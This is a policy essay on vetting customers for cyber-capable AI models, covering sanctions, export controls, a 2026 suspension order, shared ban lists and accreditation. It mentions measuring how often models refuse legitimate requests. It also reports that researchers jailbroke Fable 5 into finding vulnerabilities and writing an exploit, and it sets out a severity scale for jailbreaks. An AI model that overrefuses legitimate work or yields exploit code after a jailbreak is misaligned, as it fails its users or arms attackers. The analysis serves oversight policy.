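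The company should give each rejected applicant a reason specific enough to act on, such as "we could not confirm your employer" or "your document had expired". It could then publish how often it gave each reason. If half of all rejections came from unreadable photographs, improving the camera software would help more people than hiring reviewers.

Anthropic publishes target waiting times, but applicants need to know the actual ones. The company should publish both the median wait and the time within which it decided 95% of applications, because the median alone can miss long waits. If 90 of 100 applicants waited two days and the other ten waited 60 days, the median would be two days and the 95% figure would be 60.

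Error rates are the hardest figures to produce because a company rarely learns whether someone it rejected was honest. The company could give a random sample of rejected applications to experienced reviewers who did not know the first decision. If they would have approved 30 out of 100, it could estimate that roughly 21–39% of all its rejections were wrong, assuming the second reviewers were right. It could also have testers submit fake applications and count how many hostile ones were approved.

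To assess the cost of blocked work, Campbell and colleagues recommend measuring how often models refuse legitimate requests, how much those refusals affect the user's task, and whether the models properly account for authorization. An AI company could run this test on its public models and at every level of access, using current tasks from working defenders. Researchers could then see what they would gain by submitting a passport.

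Some of this information could help attackers. They would learn little from an approval rate for all small firms, but a rate for firms whose only proof was a CVE credit would show them which kind of proof to try. The company could give the detailed figures to an outside auditor and publish only the broader ones.

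## What the law requires and what governments decide

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically requires an AI company to verify a customer's identity before letting them use a model to write exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to do so, and also to ask for credentials and review the intended use. But sanctions and export laws limit whom they may serve. In June 2026, a US order under export law led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all customers for more than two weeks.

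### Duties in four jurisdictions

| | Must an AI company verify its customers? | Must it report suspicious use? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No general duty, but it must not serve people under sanctions | No general duty |
| European Union | No | Only serious incidents involving the most capable models |
| United Kingdom | No | No general duty |
| China | Yes, for generative AI services offered to the public in China | Yes, if it finds users breaking the law |

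The US Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial institutions to report suspicious transactions, does not cover AI companies. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but a customer's request for an exploit against a server they aren't authorized to test would not normally count as one.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice under the Act lists limiting access to vetted users as one example of a safeguard. A company could therefore vet customers to help meet its duty to reduce risk, but the Act does not require any particular check.

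A company can still break British law by ignoring what its own checks reveal. The Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A company that wrote "very likely hostile" in the unknown firm's profile and then gave the firm exploits would take a serious legal risk.

Chinese rules require providers to confirm users' real identities, for example through a phone or identity card number. If a provider finds someone using its service illegally, it must act against the user, keep records and tell the authorities. An identity check doesn't establish whether a user who claims to be testing a bank's security has the bank's permission. The rules also do little about downloaded copies of Chinese open-weight models.

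### Sanctions without a required screening method

US sanctions law forbids American companies from dealing with listed people and organisations, or supplying most services to North Korea. An American AI company would have to refuse BlueDot's North Korean customer whatever its risk rating. The law does not require companies to screen customers or prescribe how to do it. But the government can impose a civil penalty even if a company did not know whom it was serving, which makes it very hard to operate without screening.

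A firm can fall under US sanctions without appearing on any list. If listed owners hold 50% or more of a company, the restrictions also apply to that company, and the same test applies at each further layer of ownership. If the company at the top of the earlier ownership chain were listed, the restrictions would reach the testing firm at the bottom, even though the top company's indirect stake is only 42%. An AI company that has not traced a customer's owners cannot know whether serving that customer breaks the law.

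It is unclear how far sanctions apply to a model's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the main US sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include those answers. But US sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, and an AI company would be unwise to rely on the exemption when selling exploit development to a sanctioned group.

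### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer cyber safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, it received a government letter about both. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

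It was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Under export rules, a "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, or any organisation formed outside the country.

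The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify several vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. All the other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the researchers' finding, but its test result is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the order denied attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere.

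Anthropic turned both models off for everyone that day because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a widely used model. The statement accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but called for a law that sets out a transparent and fair process for doing so.

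The government eased the order in two steps. On 26 June, it let certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Citing a letter seen by Reuters, DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Bove (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

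It returned with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced programmers who were not involved in the dispute.

Neither side had an agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

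- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different attacks it helps with;
- how much work it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily others could find it.

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do the same work, so the Amazon finding would score low on the first point. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but it should not let the model's developer do the scoring alone.

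### Whether using a model counts as an export

Commerce relied on two legal provisions. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require licences for items that pose an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers the second ground factually plausible, given the models' reported abilities, but found no precedent for using it against every foreign person.

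It is harder to say whether a customer abroad who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Handing over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, would probably count as a release, but someone who uses Fable through a website never sees them.

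Commerce's record supports the view that ordinary use is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access and would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

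The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because programmers can also reconstruct source code, with difficulty, from a compiled program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreign person the compiled program as a deemed export.

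A better argument for the government might be that some of the models' answers could contain technology that the rules already control. That would support controls on particular answers, such as certain attack tools, but the June letter covered the models as a whole.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which left the main question unresolved. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that, as of July, US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access. An AI company therefore needs no general export licence to let a foreign testing firm use a hosted model, but the June order shows that the government could impose that requirement within a day.

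### Nationality or individual assessment

The June order would have cut off the genuine testing firm in the bank example, because the firm and its staff are Dutch. It would also have cut off the unknown firm, which is registered in the Netherlands, but an American front company with an American director could have kept its access.

To compare a nationality rule with individual checks, suppose that 60% of the legitimate applicants and 90% of the hostile ones in the earlier group of 10,000 were foreign. The individual checks have the same illustrative error rates as before.

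| | Legitimate applicants refused | Hostile applicants refused | Odds that an admitted customer is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all foreigners | 5,940 | 90 | 1 to 396 |
| Assess each applicant | 495 | 90 | 1 to 940 |

Both methods stop 90 attackers, but the nationality rule refuses 12 times as many honest people. The customers it admits are also more dangerous on average, because they include ten attackers either way but far fewer honest people. Attackers would also adapt. The North Korean worker hired by KnowBe4 used a real American's identity, and a nationality rule would make such identities more valuable to steal.

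AI companies would also need information they do not currently collect. A driving licence satisfies Anthropic's identity check but usually does not show citizenship. When an organisation applies, Anthropic verifies the organisation and the applicant, but not the nationality of all 75 people who might use Red Team Access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that customers would have to examine their software too, because a program or AI agent may automatically pass a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

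*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the lawyer Loveless, presents the argument that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and settle the technical argument later. Speed is a good reason for an emergency suspension, but it does not justify choosing people by nationality. An order to suspend the models for everyone would have been just as fast and had the same practical effect, and it would also have covered hostile Americans.

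References cannot replace all the information that nationality provides, because a state may be able to force its citizens to cooperate. A narrower order could have dealt with this by naming the countries and military users that concerned the government. The exemption of 26 June was an improvement because it covered organisations chosen for the work they do and let their foreign employees keep access.

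### What the rules on chips and cloud computing require

The United States came close to requiring identity checks for cloud customers. In January 2021, after Russian-linked hackers broke into government networks partly through cloud services, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign customers. The Biden administration proposed a version of the rules in January 2024. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) explains that cloud providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and IP addresses, and identify beneficial owners. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models, and the government could have made them close an account.

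A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal. Commerce does not appear to have finalised it since. Allison and Triolo doubted that providers could verify everything they would have to report, such as a customer's history of security breaches, and expected allies to resent sending so much information to Washington. They suggested that AI developers report to their own governments, which would then share selected information with each other.

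A January 2026 rule also makes "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures a condition of licences to export certain advanced chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must screen for unauthorised parties who might use the chips remotely.

In November, Commerce's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), extended its rules to data centres that rent out computing power. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop customers from getting around chip controls by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rules now require a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

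A data centre operator therefore has to know where a customer's parent company is based and roughly how much computing power the customer uses. This helps identify laboratories that train large models but, like Egan and Heim's proposal, would miss a customer who writes exploits with another company's model. The operator also doesn't have to ask whether the customer has permission to attack, for example, a bank's systems.

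### The US government as a reviewer

The US government helps choose some customers, though no law requires it to. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access "in depth in collaboration with the US government". Anthropic does not say which agency takes part, what information it receives or whether it can veto an applicant.

A government can supply evidence that no AI company has. An intelligence agency might know that the unknown firm's holding company belongs to a foreign military, which would answer the question the reviewer could not. One wrong approval at this level could harm millions of people, so getting the government's help is worth some delay.

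It also creates difficulties for foreign applicants. If the Dutch testing firm applied for access to test the bank's transfer system, a US agency might learn about weaknesses in European financial infrastructure. European rules limit who may know about a regulated test and do not mention foreign governments. Applicants also have little chance of disputing a refusal based on secret intelligence. At a minimum, Anthropic should tell applicants which agency will see their file and whether it may keep the file or use it for anything else. The Dutch firm could then get the bank's consent before applying, or leave out the bank's name until the agency has cleared the firm.

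The government's other role is to test the models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework for this. CyberScoop reports that, under the framework, developers submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before public release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline and that the tests measure whether models can carry out cyberattacks.

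Anthropic has also promised the US government early access to models, and their safeguards, when the models significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. It had earlier given CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute several versions of its classifiers to attack. Anthropic says the testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. These tests can show how dangerous access to a model would be, and so what level of vetting that access requires, but they provide no evidence about an individual customer.

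Companies may be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 26 June, while Anthropic's public model was still offline, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. The developer described this as a short-term step towards wider release. A developer that had seen what happened to Anthropic had good reason to agree. The government influenced who got access without publishing any criteria, and a rejected customer would have had no decision to appeal.

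### Legal protection for companies that vet properly

Governments could give AI companies a safe harbour, meaning protection from some legal claims if they follow set procedures. US banks have one for reporting suspicious activity, so a customer cannot successfully sue the bank over the report. A safe harbour for vetting would go further by protecting an AI company that checked a customer properly and was still deceived.

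Without protection from liability, a company may refuse customers whom the public would want it to approve. Suppose it earns $50,000 profit from a testing firm and would face a $100 million claim if the firm turned out to be hostile. It breaks even when the odds that the firm is hostile are about 1 to 2,000. It would therefore refuse a firm with odds of 1 to 1,500, even though that firm passes the earlier limit of 1 to 1,000 for exploit development. This happens because the company would pay for an attack, while most of the benefit of testing goes to the banks whose systems become safer.

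The main objection is that the threat of a lawsuit also makes companies careful. If completing a fixed list of checks protected a company from lawsuits, it might do nothing more. The unknown firm could satisfy Anthropic's published list with a single CVE credit. Victims of an attack could also lose their only realistic source of compensation, because they may never find the attacker.

Export law has a useful principle for limiting the protection. Avellar and Grunewald explain that an exporter must ask further questions when a sale raises "red flags", and that it may not avoid learning inconvenient facts, for example by discouraging customers from discussing what they will do with a product. A safe harbour on the same terms would cover a company deceived by a forged passport, but not one that ignored internet addresses tied to a hacking campaign. It could also protect the company from fines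 while leaving victims free to claim compensation. That would preserve more of the incentive to improve, though it would do less to encourage approvals.

### Sharing the names of banned customers

An attacker banned by Anthropic can apply to OpenAI the next day. A shared list would help OpenAI recognise the applicant. One existing model is Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets US banks share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism and protects them from liability when they follow its rules.

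The AI companies share more information about attack methods than about the people who use them. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to give it threat reports before publishing them. This information helps defenders recognise attacks, but it doesn't identify the customers whom reviewers at other companies should refuse.

If companies shared a list of every applicant they rejected, the 495 legitimate applicants rejected in the earlier example might lose access everywhere because of one company's mistake. Sharing automated warnings would be no better, since most flagged customers could also be legitimate. Companies could also abuse a list to exclude a rival, which is one reason to involve competition authorities.

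A shared list of banned customers should contain only bans that a human reviewer has confirmed with strong evidence, such as a forged letter of authorization or an attack on a system outside the agreed scope. Each entry should give the reason for the ban and an expiry date, and the customer named should be able to challenge it. A second company that finds a match should investigate before deciding what to do. A careful state-linked group would return under new names, so the list would work best against criminals who reuse documents, payment cards or companies.

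### An independent accreditor

An independent body could check a testing firm once and issue a result that every AI company accepts. The firm would not have to describe its business separately to several companies that may compete with it. A researcher who publishes under a pseudonym could reveal her name only to the independent body.

Avellar and Grunewald describe a similar arrangement for chip exports. BIS would approve private auditors to check buyers, or to review how well sellers had checked them. They argue this would let a small agency oversee far more sales. Each auditor would complete a standard report on the buyer's identity, owners, affiliations, intended use, sanctions results, warning signs and overall risk. No such accreditation system exists yet, and they rate audits of sellers' customer checks as only moderately effective.

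If a single accreditor vetted customers for all AI companies, an attacker would have one chance to be approved instead of several. Suppose three companies each approve 10% of hostile applicants, and their mistakes are independent. An attacker who applies to all three has a 27% chance of being approved by at least one (1 − 0.9³). A single accreditor with the same error rate would cut that to 10%, but an attacker who deceived it would gain access to all three companies. The average number of companies the attacker gains access to is the same under either system.

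Auditors may also be lenient with the customers who pay them, and an in-person visit does not prevent deception. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment over chip smuggling, in which the defendants allegedly put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

An accreditor would be most useful for checking facts that change slowly, such as who owns a firm, whether its testers are qualified and how it stores exploits. The AI company would still have to confirm permission for sensitive tests and watch for unexpected targets, because a firm could still attack the wrong target after being accredited. A government agency or an industry fund could pay the accreditor, so that its income would not depend on approving applicants.
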